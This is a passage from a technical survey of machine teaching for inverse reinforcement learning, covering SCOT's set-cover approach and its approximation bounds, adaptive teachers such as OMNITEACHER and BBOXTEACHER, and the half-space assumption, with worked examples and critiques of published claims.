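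In Brown and Niekum's grid example, the volume method also finishes with zero uncertainty, although the learner has no evidence about whether red cells are better or worse than grey ones and has seen no demonstration from the upper right start state. More samples do not help, because a random vector almost never satisfies an equality exactly. A teacher could avoid the problem by always showing the same one of two tied actions, but would then never teach the learner that they are equally good. The algorithm could instead measure area within the surviving slice, but it would have to detect each equality and continue in one fewer dimension.

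## Choosing demonstrations that cover every necessary constraint

The volume method fails when it cannot estimate how many rewards remain possible. Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't need that estimate. It lists the constraints that define the BEC of the teacher's policy, then picks demonstrations until every constraint follows from at least one demonstration.

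### Teaching as a set-cover problem

The goal in a set-cover problem is to find the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every item on a list. In Brown and Niekum's version, the items are the non-redundant constraints of the teacher's policy. Each trajectory the teacher could show is a set containing the listed constraints that its actions establish.

The policy for the six-cell grid has two necessary constraints, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0. The trajectory from the top right cell covers both, so SCOT shows only that one. Every other trajectory covers only w0 ≤ 0. The trajectory from the bottom middle cell also establishes that w1 ≤ w0, but SCOT does not count this because it is not one of the two necessary constraints. SCOT therefore ranks this trajectory no higher than the one from the bottom left cell, even though it leaves 12.5% of the square of possible weights and the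 bottom left one leaves 50%.

If demonstrations leave out even one non-redundant constraint, their behavioral equivalence class (BEC) is larger than the policy's, because no combination of the policy's other constraints implies the missing one. Similarly, *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* proves that covering every non-redundant constraint is both necessary and sufficient for teaching a learner that copies actions. In one of its examples, a board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The teacher always picks the most expensive diamond and breaks ties by taking the one furthest right. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the whole rule because, with two features, only two constraints are non-redundant.

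That theorem assumes a single best action in every state, but SCOT also works when actions tie. In the example with copper, silver and gold, the volume method stopped before it had shown gold. SCOT's list includes the constraint that gold is worth at least as much as silver, so SCOT continues until it has shown the teacher taking gold.

Ties can still make SCOT show more demonstrations than necessary. Suppose the example has a third room, where the teacher takes gold and rejects copper and lead. Copper and silver are equal, so "gold is worth at least as much as copper" and "gold is worth at least as much as silver" are now the same constraint. The redundancy test deletes whichever one it reaches first. If it deletes the one about silver, a demonstration in room 3 covers all the remaining constraints on gold. If it deletes the one about copper, SCOT shows room 3 for the lead constraint and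 room 2 for the silver one, because it counts a constraint as covered only when a demonstration produces the exact inequality on its list.

### The five steps

SCOT takes the environment and the true weights, and works as follows:

1. Find the teacher's optimal policy, then its feature counts. The policy is the only full planning problem in the procedure. The feature counts satisfy μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′)], where s′ is the next state and μ(s′) counts features from there under the policy. For a nine-by-nine grid with eight features, this is one system of 81 linear equations with eight right-hand sides.
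2. Write down the policy's constraints. With four actions and one best action per cell, the same grid has 81 × 3 = 243.
3. Remove duplicates and redundant constraints, which takes one linear program for each distinct constraint.
4. Follow the policy for a fixed number of steps from each start state, and record which listed constraints each trajectory covers. A deterministic policy needs one trajectory per start state and a stochastic policy needs several.
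5. Pick the trajectory that covers the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until none remain.

SCOT does not need to run an IRL algorithm or draw the samples that the volume method uses. With ten million samples and 81 candidates, a direct implementation of the volume method would make 810 million checks before each pick.

The loop in SCOT's published pseudo-code can run forever if the candidates from step 4 don't cover every constraint. Brown and Niekum state that SCOT always terminates, because showing every optimal state-action pair would cover every constraint, but the candidates may not include every optimal pair. Suppose the task in the six-cell grid always starts in the bottom row. No candidate then visits the top right cell, so none covers w1 ≤ 2.539w0, and the loop never ends. Random tie-breaking can cause the same failure. If SCOT generates five trajectories from the room with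 copper and silver, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five take the same metal. Stopping the loop when no candidate covers anything new fixes the problem.

### How close SCOT comes to the minimum

Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. This cannot be literally true, because 1 − 1/e is less than 1 (about 0.632). If the minimum were 10, that factor would give about six demonstrations, fewer than the minimum.

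The ratio that bounds the volume method's greedy picks applies only when the number of picks is fixed. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998) prove it for covering problems of that kind in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*. SCOT instead must cover every necessary constraint, and it tries to do so with few picks.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are six constraints and three trajectories, which cover {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. SCOT starts with {1, 2, 4, 5} because it is the largest. No single trajectory covers both of the remaining constraints, 3 and 6, so SCOT shows all three trajectories, even though {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} would have been enough. After two picks it has covered five of the six constraints, or 83%, which satisfies the bound of 1 − 1/e, but it uses 50% more demonstrations than necessary to cover all six.

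Inverting the ratio does not correct the paper's statement either, because SCOT can need more than 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the minimum. Suppose there are 30 constraints and two trajectories, E and F, that cover 15 each and together cover them all. Four other trajectories, A to D, cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints with no overlap, and each shares half of its constraints with E and half with F.

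| Pick | New constraints from E or F | Greedy choice | Constraints left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | A, with 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 7 | B, with 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | C, with 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | D, with 2 | 0 |

SCOT uses four demonstrations, while the minimum is two. If the constraints were arranged in the same way, it would use five for 62 constraints and six for 126, but the minimum would still be two. Therefore, no constant factor bounds the ratio of SCOT's number of demonstrations to the minimum for every problem.

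The true guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, and *Set Cover (unweighted version)* gives a short proof. Let OPT be the smallest number of demonstrations that covers all n constraints. By the same reasoning as for the volume method, each pick covers at least 1/OPT of what remains. After k picks, the number of uncovered constraints is therefore at most

n(1 − 1/OPT)^k ≤ n·e^(−k/OPT).

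This falls below 1 once k reaches OPT × ln n, rounded up, so SCOT needs at most about ln n times the minimum number of demonstrations. The works Brown and Niekum cite for their ratio include Wolsey's *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem* (1982), which concerns full coverage, where the guarantee is logarithmic.

A tighter bound depends on d, the largest number of constraints that any one trajectory covers. Split the cost of each pick equally among the constraints that it newly covers. Now take any demonstration in the best possible set. When SCOT covers the first of its d constraints, that constraint pays at most 1/d, because SCOT could have picked this demonstration instead. The next pays at most 1/(d − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. SCOT therefore uses at most

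H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/d

times the minimum. When each demonstration is a single state-action pair and there are four actions, d is at most 3 and the factor is at most 1.83. A 20-step trajectory could cover up to 60 constraints, for a factor of 4.68. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* gives the factor for single pairs as log(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions that is 0.69, which is again impossible, whereas H(2) gives 1.5.

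No efficient algorithm is likely to improve much on the logarithm in general. In *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998), Feige proved that beating ln n by any constant factor would give unexpectedly fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Moshkovitz reports that Dinur and Steurer later completed the proof of a stronger result, that achieving such an approximation is NP-hard.

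Teaching problems can produce any case of set cover, including the hard ones, so these results matter for teaching. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* shows this for a learner that copies the teacher, and its construction carries over to IRL. The construction has one start state for each set. The teacher's action there leads to a state where all features are zero, and each alternative leads to a state with features that the teacher dislikes. All later moves are forced. With three features, the constraints can point in different directions around a circular cone, so none is redundant. The problem with 30 constraints can therefore arise as a teaching problem in a single environment.

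There is little evidence on how often SCOT misses the minimum in ordinary tasks. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, a greedy cover found the smallest set of states at all 12 sizes of an artificial problem with a known solution. But the test was easy, because each state in that set covers a constraint that no other state covers, so any successful method has to choose it.

### When full coverage is more than the learner needs

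Demonstrations that cover every necessary constraint put the learner's weights inside the policy's BEC, which guarantees zero policy loss as long as the weights are not on its boundary. The guarantee holds for every learner that turns each demonstrated action into half-space constraints, including Bayesian IRL if the demonstrations contain no errors. Because it covers even the worst reward such a learner could choose, it often requires more demonstrations than a given task or learner needs.

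A policy has constraints for every state, including states that the agent never visits. If the task in the six-cell grid always starts in the bottom row, a learner with weights of (−1, −2) follows a best route from every start. It would go wrong only in the top right cell, which its routes never enter. The learner therefore does not need the constraint that SCOT cannot cover in this version of the grid.

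Some constraints matter very little to the teacher. Suppose the task can start anywhere and the true weights are (−1, −2.6). A learner that takes the shortcut from the top right cell then loses only 0.05, but SCOT still includes the demonstration that rules this out. The formal teaching problem allows a tolerance ε for small losses, but SCOT does not use it.

The learner's rule for choosing among rewards can also make up for a missing demonstration. In the five-state example, covering every constraint takes two state-action pairs, action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. Suppose the teacher shows only the second pair to a learner that picks the weight vector of length 1 that gives the demonstrated action the largest advantage. That learner gives silver a weight of 0 and gold a weight of 1, so it also acts correctly in state 1, unlike Lopes and Melo's learner. A teacher that knows exactly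 which learner it has can sometimes use fewer demonstrations than SCOT, but it has to run the learner's algorithm to find out whether fewer are enough.

### Results on random grids

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. They then used a Bayesian IRL algorithm to search for the most likely reward and compared the resulting policy with the teacher's.

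| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10 thousand samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12.4 |

SCOT took about a second per grid, while the volume method took almost three hours with its largest sample. Removing redundant constraints requires solving many linear programs, but it saves time overall because the remaining covering problem is much smaller.

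SCOT's learner chose a wrong action in about half a cell per grid on average, although in theory it should have made no errors. The likely cause is the search for a reward, which took 10,000 random steps through the possible weights. Brown and Niekum attribute the slightly different results with and without redundant constraints to the same randomness.

The comparison with the volume method mixes the effects of which pairs it chose and when it stopped. The volume method stopped after half as many pairs as SCOT. Random pairs did far better, but there were twice as many of them. Brown and Niekum did not run the volume method until it had chosen 17 pairs, so the table shows that its stopping rule fails on these grids but gives little evidence about the quality of its choices. On Cakmak and Lopes's maps, which had only three features, its choices were much better than random ones.

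Random selection comes surprisingly close to SCOT in loss. Its loss is 15 times as large, but the difference is only 0.014, while the volume method's losses range from 0.555 to 1.722. Brown and Niekum report no measure of spread across the 20 grids, so it is hard to tell how reliable such a small difference is. The two methods differ more clearly in their share of wrong actions. After random teaching, the learner chose wrongly in about eight of the 81 cells, but those mistakes added very little to the loss, probably because the chosen actions were nearly as good as the best ones.

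Brown and Niekum drew 20 random pairs per grid. The table's average of 17.7 is about what remains after removing repeats, since 20 draws from 81 cells hit 17.8 different cells on average. This sample size also helped the random teacher, because it was close to the number of pairs SCOT chose. Random selection has no rule for when to stop, whereas SCOT stops when its list is empty. Brown and Niekum conclude that SCOT significantly reduces the number of pairs needed compared with random selection, but supporting that would require results for random teaching at many sample sizes, and the table reports only one.

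If the agent has the usual four actions, the bound for single pairs implies that SCOT's total is at most 1.83 times the smallest cover of its list. SCOT averages 17.2 pairs here, so the smallest covers average between 9.4 and 17.2.

### A yardstick for active learners

Brown and Niekum also used SCOT to estimate the best an active learner could do. They generated 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. Each question named a state, and the answer was an optimal 20-step trajectory from that state. After every answer, they used Bayesian IRL to update the best guess at the reward and measured the policy loss of that guess.

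They compared SCOT's sequence of demonstrations with four ways of choosing questions:

- *Maximum entropy* asks about the state where the learner is least sure which action is best.
- *Maximum information gain* asks for the trajectory that it expects to change the learner's beliefs about the reward the most.
- *Maximum value at risk* considers the rewards that are still plausible and asks about the state where the learner's current choice could be most costly, measured by the 95th percentile of the loss.
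- *Random* picks any state.

All four strategies performed similarly for the first few questions. Later, maximum entropy did no better than random, and the other two outperformed both. Maximum value at risk came closest to SCOT. Brown and Niekum take this result as a sign that little room for improvement remains on tasks like these.

Brown and Niekum sometimes call this benchmark a lower bound on the number of questions, but an active learner could need fewer. In the case with six constraints, a lucky learner could ask for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and finish in two questions, while SCOT took three. Dividing SCOT's total by H(d) does give a lower bound on the number of trajectories needed for full coverage, though a loose one. If SCOT shows six trajectories and no trajectory can cover more than eight constraints, the minimum is at least 6/2.72, which rounds up to three. On grids this small,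 an exact set-cover solver might well find the minimum.

Even the exact minimum would not bound this experiment's curves, which show loss after each question. SCOT orders its demonstrations by how many constraints they cover, but some constraints can matter far more than others. An active learner that first asks about the mistakes that add the most loss could have a lower loss than SCOT after three questions, even if SCOT finishes sooner. It could also reach zero loss before covering every constraint, if its best guess happens to be right. So a strategy that does much worse than SCOT clearly has room to improve, and one that matches SCOT may too.

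### Continuous states

SCOT builds its list of constraints by going through every state, which is impossible when states are continuous, such as positions on a road. Brown and Niekum propose sampling start states, following the policy from each, and treating the constraints from those trajectories as the full list. Every constraint then comes from some candidate demonstration, so this version terminates. Existing methods can estimate the feature counts in continuous environments, even without a model of how actions change the state. Brown and Niekum leave testing this extension to future work.

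The main risk is that the sample misses the most informative states. Suppose a demonstration from position x, between 0 and 1, shows that mud is at least 1 + x times as bad as grass. The tightest limit is 2, at x = 1. With nine random start positions, the largest x is 0.9 on average, so the tightest limit in the list is about 1.9. A learner that thinks mud is 1.95 times as bad would satisfy every limit in the list and still choose wrongly from positions above 0.95.

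More samples shrink this gap. But with three or more features, the BEC can have a curved boundary, like an ice-cream cone. Each point around the curve then adds a necessary constraint, and no finite set of demonstrations covers them all. SCOT also counts a constraint as covered only if its direction matches exactly. Because of estimation errors, two estimates of the same constraint will differ slightly, so SCOT would need a tolerance for treating them as one. The exact guarantee would then no longer hold, although the resulting loss may be small.

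### Later uses and objections

Brown and colleagues adapted SCOT to test robots. They generated its teaching trajectories, hid the actions, and asked the robot what it would do in each state. On random grids, these tests were almost perfectly accurate. They used fewer questions than the rule based on critical states, but more than a rule that asks only about the states behind the non-redundant constraints. This is because SCOT minimises the number of trajectories, so even if two states in a trajectory cover every constraint, the test also asks about all the others. On a map of an island, for instance, SCOT chose a very informative path near the water that included several redundant states.

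Research on teaching people uses the same constraints in different procedures. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a demonstration's BEC to measure how much a person would learn from it about a robot's reward. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) also selects demonstrations by their BECs, but adds tests in which the person predicts the robot's behaviour, followed by feedback and further tests. Larian and colleagues extend the covering approach to several environments and types of feedback.

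The most common objection to SCOT is that it fixes all its demonstrations before teaching begins. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) raise this objection against both SCOT and the volume method in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare teaching to driving lessons, where an instructor who notices that a student cannot park chooses the next exercise accordingly.

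*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) tested SCOT on a learner in a simulated driving task. A teacher that adapted to the learner's current policy consistently did better than SCOT. The learner does not satisfy SCOT's assumptions. It adjusts its reward a little after each demonstration, so seeing an action once does not ensure that its reward will satisfy the corresponding inequality from then on. Its reward is also a nonlinear function of the features. When SCOT's batch ran out, Yengera and colleagues continued with random demonstrations because the learner still needed practice.

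## Choosing the next demonstration from what the learner does now

SCOT and the volume method choose a set of demonstrations for a learner that keeps every constraint it has seen. The order of the demonstrations does not affect what such a learner concludes, and repeating one teaches it nothing. When a learner instead adjusts its weights in small steps, the effect of a demonstration depends on the learner's current weights, so the teacher has to plan a sequence. Kamalaruban and colleagues designed two teachers for this kind of learner.

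### A learner that moves in small steps

Their learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumes that an agent favours actions with higher value but keeps some randomness. With weights w, it follows a soft policy:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a.

V(s) is a smoothed version of the best Q-value in the state. After a demonstration ξ that starts in state s, the learner changes its weights from w_t to

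w_{t+1} = w_t + η(μ(ξ) − μ(π_t, s)).

Here μ(ξ) is the demonstration's feature counts, μ(π_t, s) is the feature counts the learner's current policy would collect from the same start, and η is a step size. The learner raises the weight of features that appear more often in the demonstration than they would under its own policy, and lowers the weight of those that appear less often. If the weight vector grows beyond a fixed length, the learner scales it back.

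Suppose room 1 offers silver or gold, room 2 offers copper or gold, and the teacher always takes gold. The learner starts with all weights at zero and a step size of 1, so in room 1 it takes each metal half the time. One demonstration there lowers the weight on silver by 0.5 and raises the weight on gold by 0.5. The learner now takes gold in room 1 73% of the time, so a second identical demonstration moves both weights by only 0.27.

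The order of the demonstrations also matters. If the teacher gives one demonstration in room 1 and then one in room 2, silver ends at −0.5 and copper at −0.38. Reversing the order swaps the two values.

The scale of the weights also affects this learner's behaviour. It takes gold 73% of the time with the teacher's own weights of 1 for silver and 2 for gold, but 99.995% of the time with weights of 10 and 20. A learner that always maximises its return would behave the same way with either pair.

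### OMNITEACHER: steering towards target weights

Kamalaruban and colleagues' first teacher, OMNITEACHER, knows the learner's current weights and exactly how it updates them. It also has target weights v, under which the soft policy performs nearly as well as the teacher's. At each step it considers every start state s and every trajectory ξ that its own policy could produce from there, and shows the one that minimises

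‖w_t + η(μ(ξ) − μ(π_t, s)) − v‖.

The teacher predicts how each demonstration would change the learner and picks the one that would bring the learner closest to the target. Liu and colleagues had earlier used this approach on regression and classification tasks, and *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) extends their line of work to training neural networks.

The teacher uses target weights v instead of w*, because a soft learner with weights w* may still make too many mistakes. To find v, the teacher samples trajectories from its own policy and fits the weights that would make the learner most likely to produce them. For eight features, an accuracy of 0.1 in the feature counts and 95% confidence, Kamalaruban and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of about 9,200 trajectories. The learner never sees these trajectories, so they don't count as demonstrations.

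Kamalaruban and colleagues say that, for linear rewards, there are always weights that match the teacher's return exactly. Room 1 is a counterexample, because a soft learner with finite weights always has some chance of taking silver. Their main theorem requires only a target whose policy loss is at most half the tolerated loss ε.

By the theorem, OMNITEACHER brings the policy loss below ε within O(log 1/ε) demonstrations. If each demonstration closes at least a fraction β of the remaining distance to v, the distance after t demonstrations is at most (1 − β)^t times the initial distance. With β = 0.1, reducing the distance tenfold takes at most about 22 more demonstrations, however close the learner already is.

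This requires a "rich" teacher, one that always has a demonstration that pushes the weights almost straight at the target. With a discount factor of 0.9, eight features, rewards between −1 and 1, and a tolerated loss of 0.1 (1% of the largest possible return), the proof requires the weights to come within about 10⁻⁹ of the target. The permitted deviation from a straight push is proportional to the square of that distance, or about 10⁻¹⁸. A teacher that can show only real routes through a small environment won't meet this condition.

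Even when every demonstration points in exactly the right direction, β can shrink as the learner improves. In room 1 the only possible demonstration is taking gold, and each one moves the weights less than the one before. The learner needs 50 demonstrations before its chance of taking silver falls below 1%, and 500 before it falls below 0.1%. The count grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is far faster than log(1/ε). The theorem still holds because the constant hidden in its O(·) bound depends on β, but the example shows that this constant can vary with ε.

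*Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 workshop paper by Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, shows that random demonstrations are enough after O(1/ε²) steps. This bound is not directly comparable to the much smaller log(1/ε) bound for informed teaching, because it concerns how well the learner's average weights predict the teacher's actions rather than the distance to v. Both are also upper bounds, so neither shows that a random teacher needs that many steps.

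### BBOXTEACHER: testing the learner

A teacher rarely knows a learner's weights and update rule. Kamalaruban and colleagues' second teacher, BBOXTEACHER, knows neither, and finds out what the learner does by testing it. After every B demonstrations, the learner performs k runs from each start state, and the teacher estimates the learner's feature counts μ̂(s) from them. It then shows the demonstration that maximises

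|w*·(μ̂(s) − μ(ξ))|.

This is the difference in true return between the learner's behavior from s and the teacher's. BBOXTEACHER therefore picks the s where the learner's return currently falls furthest below the teacher's.

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers in a driving simulator with eight types of two-lane road, labelled T0 to T7, and five roads of each type. The 40 roads are separate regions of a single environment with 800 states. The car moves forward at every step and can go left, right or straight. The teacher's weights include −10 for hitting a pedestrian, −5 for hitting a car, −1 for driving on stones, −0.5 for grass and −1 for using a lane reserved for cars with several occupants (an HOV lane). The learner had already trained on T0 to T3, which cover traffic and stones, but still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and the HOV lane.

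Averaged over 10 runs, OMNITEACHER brought the weights to the target fastest. BBOXTEACHER was slower but still much faster than random demonstrations. But on the HOV roads, BBOXTEACHER reduced the policy loss faster than OMNITEACHER because it chooses demonstrations where the loss is largest.

The tests used B = 5 and k = 5. With 40 start states, the learner makes 200 test runs for every five demonstrations, or 40 per demonstration. The count of demonstrations does not include these runs. They may be a negligible burden for software, but a driving instructor could not ask a student to do that many.

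Neither teacher has a built-in syllabus, but both produced sensible ones. BBOXTEACHER mostly chose roads with features that the learner had not yet mastered, and it stayed on the same type for five demonstrations at a time because its estimate changed only after each test. In the 2018 workshop version, when the learner lacked only the HOV and pedestrian skills, the informed teacher started with the HOV lane and added pedestrians later. HOV cells made up half of the T7 road, while pedestrians occupied only a tenth of the cells in T6.

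BBOXTEACHER's rule fails badly when the learner is losing reward on something it cannot learn. In a second experiment, the teacher's reward was +1 for driving in the HOV lane but −5 if police were present there, and police elsewhere made no difference. No linear reward can express this, because if the HOV lane is worth 1, police must be worth −6 to bring the total to −5, and the learner would then avoid police everywhere.

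When the learner was limited to linear rewards, BBOXTEACHER kept choosing the road type with police in the HOV lane (T8) because the loss there was always the largest. The learner made no progress on T8 and got no help with other road types, so its overall loss was worse than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a nonlinear reward that could represent the combination of police and an HOV lane. BBOXTEACHER measures how much the learner has left to learn without accounting for how much it can learn. Checking whether the loss on a road was still falling would have revealed the problem.

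### Ranking demonstrations by relative difficulty

Yengera and colleagues looked for a rule that needs neither the learner's update rule nor the true reward. They define the difficulty of a demonstration for an agent as

Ψ(ξ) = 1 / Π π(a | s),

where the product runs over all the state-action pairs in ξ. A route that an agent would almost certainly take has a difficulty near 1, and an unlikely route has a high one. The teacher shows the demonstration with the largest ratio of the learner's difficulty to its own. Suppose the teacher always takes the same three actions on a route, and the learner would take them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The ratio is then 1/0.405, or about 2.5. A teacher that never randomises has a difficulty of 1 on all its own routes, so it simply shows the route that the learner is least likely to take.

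This rule is closely related to OMNITEACHER's. In a deterministic task without discounting, the soft learner follows a route from a given start with probability proportional to exp(w·μ(ξ)). The logarithm of the ratio is therefore (v − w_t)·μ(ξ) plus a term that is the same for every route from that start. Among those routes, maximising the ratio picks the one whose feature counts reach furthest in the direction from the learner's weights w_t to the target weights v, although the teacher never sees the learner's weights. The extra term depends on the start state, because each start has its own set of possible routes, so the two rules match exactly only when the teacher compares routes from one start. Yengera and colleagues' proof treats the term as the same for all demonstrations.

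Yengera and colleagues also state that their rule brings the learner within a distance ε of the target after O(log 1/ε) demonstrations. For any ε up to 4, however, the conditions in their proof restrict this result to learners that are already within ε of the target before teaching starts. Let d be the learner's initial distance from the target, L the greatest length that a vector of feature counts can have, and β a fraction with the same role as before. The proof requires ηL to be at most ε²β²/4 and defines β so that βd is at most ηL. Together these give d ≤ ε²β/4, which is less than ε when ε is at most 4, because β is below 1. The support for the rule therefore comes from its link to OMNITEACHER and from experiments.

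The rule beat SCOT in Yengera and colleagues' driving task, which used the nonlinear reward for HOV lanes and a learner able to represent it. Averaged over 10 runs, it also did better than OMNITEACHER and random demonstrations, and about as well as BBOXTEACHER. Ranking demonstrations by either difficulty score alone did worse. They show the gains as learning curves and don't report how many demonstrations the rule saved.

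OMNITEACHER did poorly for one of the learners. A nonlinear reward makes the learner's problem non-convex, so aiming for a fixed set of weights may work badly.

A gradient learner may also need old lessons again, because it can forget them. The teacher returned to crowded roads (T1) late in training, after the learner had become worse at a skill it had already mastered. A half-space learner can't forget this way, because later constraints never remove earlier ones.

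The teacher did about as well when it saw the learner's exact policy only once every 40 steps as when it observed the policy continuously, and slightly better at some points late in training. Yengera and colleagues suggest that this is possible because always choosing the demonstration that looks best next isn't necessarily the best overall plan.

They also used the ratio without a teacher, to order training tasks for a neural network that copies demonstrated actions. They replaced the teacher's score with a hand-made measure of each task's difficulty. On two kinds of navigation puzzle, the network learned faster with this order than with a random one. Ranking tasks by the learner's difficulty alone worked about as well.

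### Seeing only one attempt per round

Both rules assume that the teacher can observe the learner from every start state. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allow the teacher to see just one trajectory per round. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Ask the learner for a trajectory from the start state with the highest value at risk, where a wrong estimate of its policy could cost the most. Each older trajectory counts for 0.4 times as much as the next one.
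2. Estimate the learner's current weights by IRL, starting from the previous estimate and using only the new trajectory.
3. Show the demonstration with the highest difficulty ratio under that estimate.

The teacher therefore has to run IRL on the learner. Zayanov and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 40 roads with a learner that copies actions directly and averaged the results over 16 runs. The table shows how many rounds passed before the learner's policy loss fell to each level.

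| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| Sees one trajectory from a start it chooses | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Sees one trajectory from a random start | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Sees one trajectory, uses unmodified methods | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Shows random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |

The full algorithm needed about half as many rounds as random teaching to reach each loss level. Choosing where to test the learner saved five or six rounds at first, but only three by the time the loss reached 0.5. The unmodified methods assume that all the learner's trajectories come from one unchanging agent. A teacher using them did well for the first six rounds, because few outdated trajectories had accumulated, but ended up slower than a teacher that ignored the learner.

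Each round of the full algorithm includes a run by the learner as well as a demonstration. Reaching a loss of 0.5 took 46 demonstrations and 46 learner runs, or 92 in total, compared with 96 random demonstrations. The totals were 16 compared with 16 for a loss of 2, and 38 compared with 36 for a loss of 1. If watching the learner drive takes as much effort as driving for it, the algorithm saves almost nothing on these roads. It helps when the teacher's time is scarce and the learner has time to spare.

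### When watching the learner helps

The driving results favour teachers that adapt over SCOT, but SCOT assumes a different learner. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) asked how many fewer examples a teacher needs if it can watch the learner. They studied classification tasks in which the learner always holds a hypothesis that fits every example so far. If the learner's way of choosing among those hypotheses does not depend on its current one, watching the learner does not reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case.

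The same reasoning applies to the half-space learner. A teacher that remembers what it has shown can work out every constraint the learner holds, so fixing the demonstrations in advance doesn't increase the number SCOT needs in the worst case. Watching the learner could still let a teacher stop early when the learner happens to settle on a good reward.

Chen and colleagues also point out that observing a gradient learner does not help if the update rule is deterministic and the teacher knows both the rule and the learner's starting weights, because the teacher can simulate the whole lesson beforehand. OMNITEACHER meets these conditions, so it could compute its full sequence of demonstrations before teaching begins. Its advantage over a one-shot method comes from having an accurate model of the learner. BBOXTEACHER and the difficulty ratio have no such model, so they need observation.

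Observing the learner can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the learner moves to a nearby hypothesis after each example and several are equally near, so that the teacher can't predict which one it will choose. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the learner has to find one or two rectangles on a grid. A teacher who doesn't observe the learner needs more examples than one who does, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of cells inside the learner's first guess. These results are for classification, and no similar bound exists for the IRL learners in the driving experiments.

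When the learner is a person, nobody knows the update rule. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* reports that, in earlier work, a fixed sequence of computed demonstrations improved people's answers about the later concepts but worsened their answers about the earlier ones. When a person answers a test wrongly, the closed-loop method compares the route they predicted with the correct one and derives a half-space constraint on what they seem to believe. It keeps a large sample of possible beliefs, gives less weight to those that conflict with the answers, and uses the weighted sample to choose further demonstrations. With this method, people's test answers had 43% less regret than with a baseline.

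A teacher benefits from observing even a half-space learner if that learner also learns from someone else. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies this case with a teacher that shows pairs of trajectories and says which is better. Each pair rules out part of the space of weights. Ruling out half of the remaining weights counts as one bit, and ruling out three quarters counts as two. If the teacher doesn't know that the learner has already gained two bits from someone else, it may choose a pair that it expects to add two bits but that adds none, because the learner has already ruled out all those weights.

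They simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each, with between 10 and 30 features, and measured the rounds needed to reach an average alignment of 0.8 with the true weights (1 would be a perfect match). The number grew in proportion to the number of features. With 20 features, it comes to roughly:

- 32 rounds when the learner chose its own questions
- 16 when every teacher always knew exactly what the learner believed
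- 22 when each teacher knew only about its own rounds
- 19 when the learner also made a statement about its beliefs at the start of each turn

Outdated information therefore reduced the teachers' speed advantage over the learner by more than a third, and the statements recovered about half of that loss. The learner chose the statement that would most correct the teacher's model of it. When the learner instead summarised its average belief, the statements helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

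Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people take turns with a hidden co-teacher to teach a simulated robot to set a table. The corrective statements again led to better final alignment than no statements or plain summaries, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences, respectively). In the rounds that the participants taught, the corrective statements had no clear advantage over the summaries.

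## When the learner's features, limits or dynamics differ from the teacher's

SCOT's guarantee covers only learners that satisfy what Brown and Niekum call the half-space assumption: once a learner has seen action a in state s, it accepts only rewards for which

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every action b.

Gradient learners violate this assumption because they update their reward estimates in small steps. Other learners are harder to teach because they see different features from the teacher, cannot do what the teacher does, or have a wrong model of how the teacher behaves.

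### Which learners satisfy the half-space assumption

Brown and Niekum prove that three common IRL algorithms satisfy the assumption when the demonstrations contain no errors. The proof starts with Bayesian IRL, which gives a demonstrated action the probability

exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, b)), summed over the actions b.

The parameter α expresses how confident the learner is that the demonstrator picks the best action. Dividing through by the numerator gives

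1 / Σ exp(α(Q*(s, b) − Q*(s, a))).

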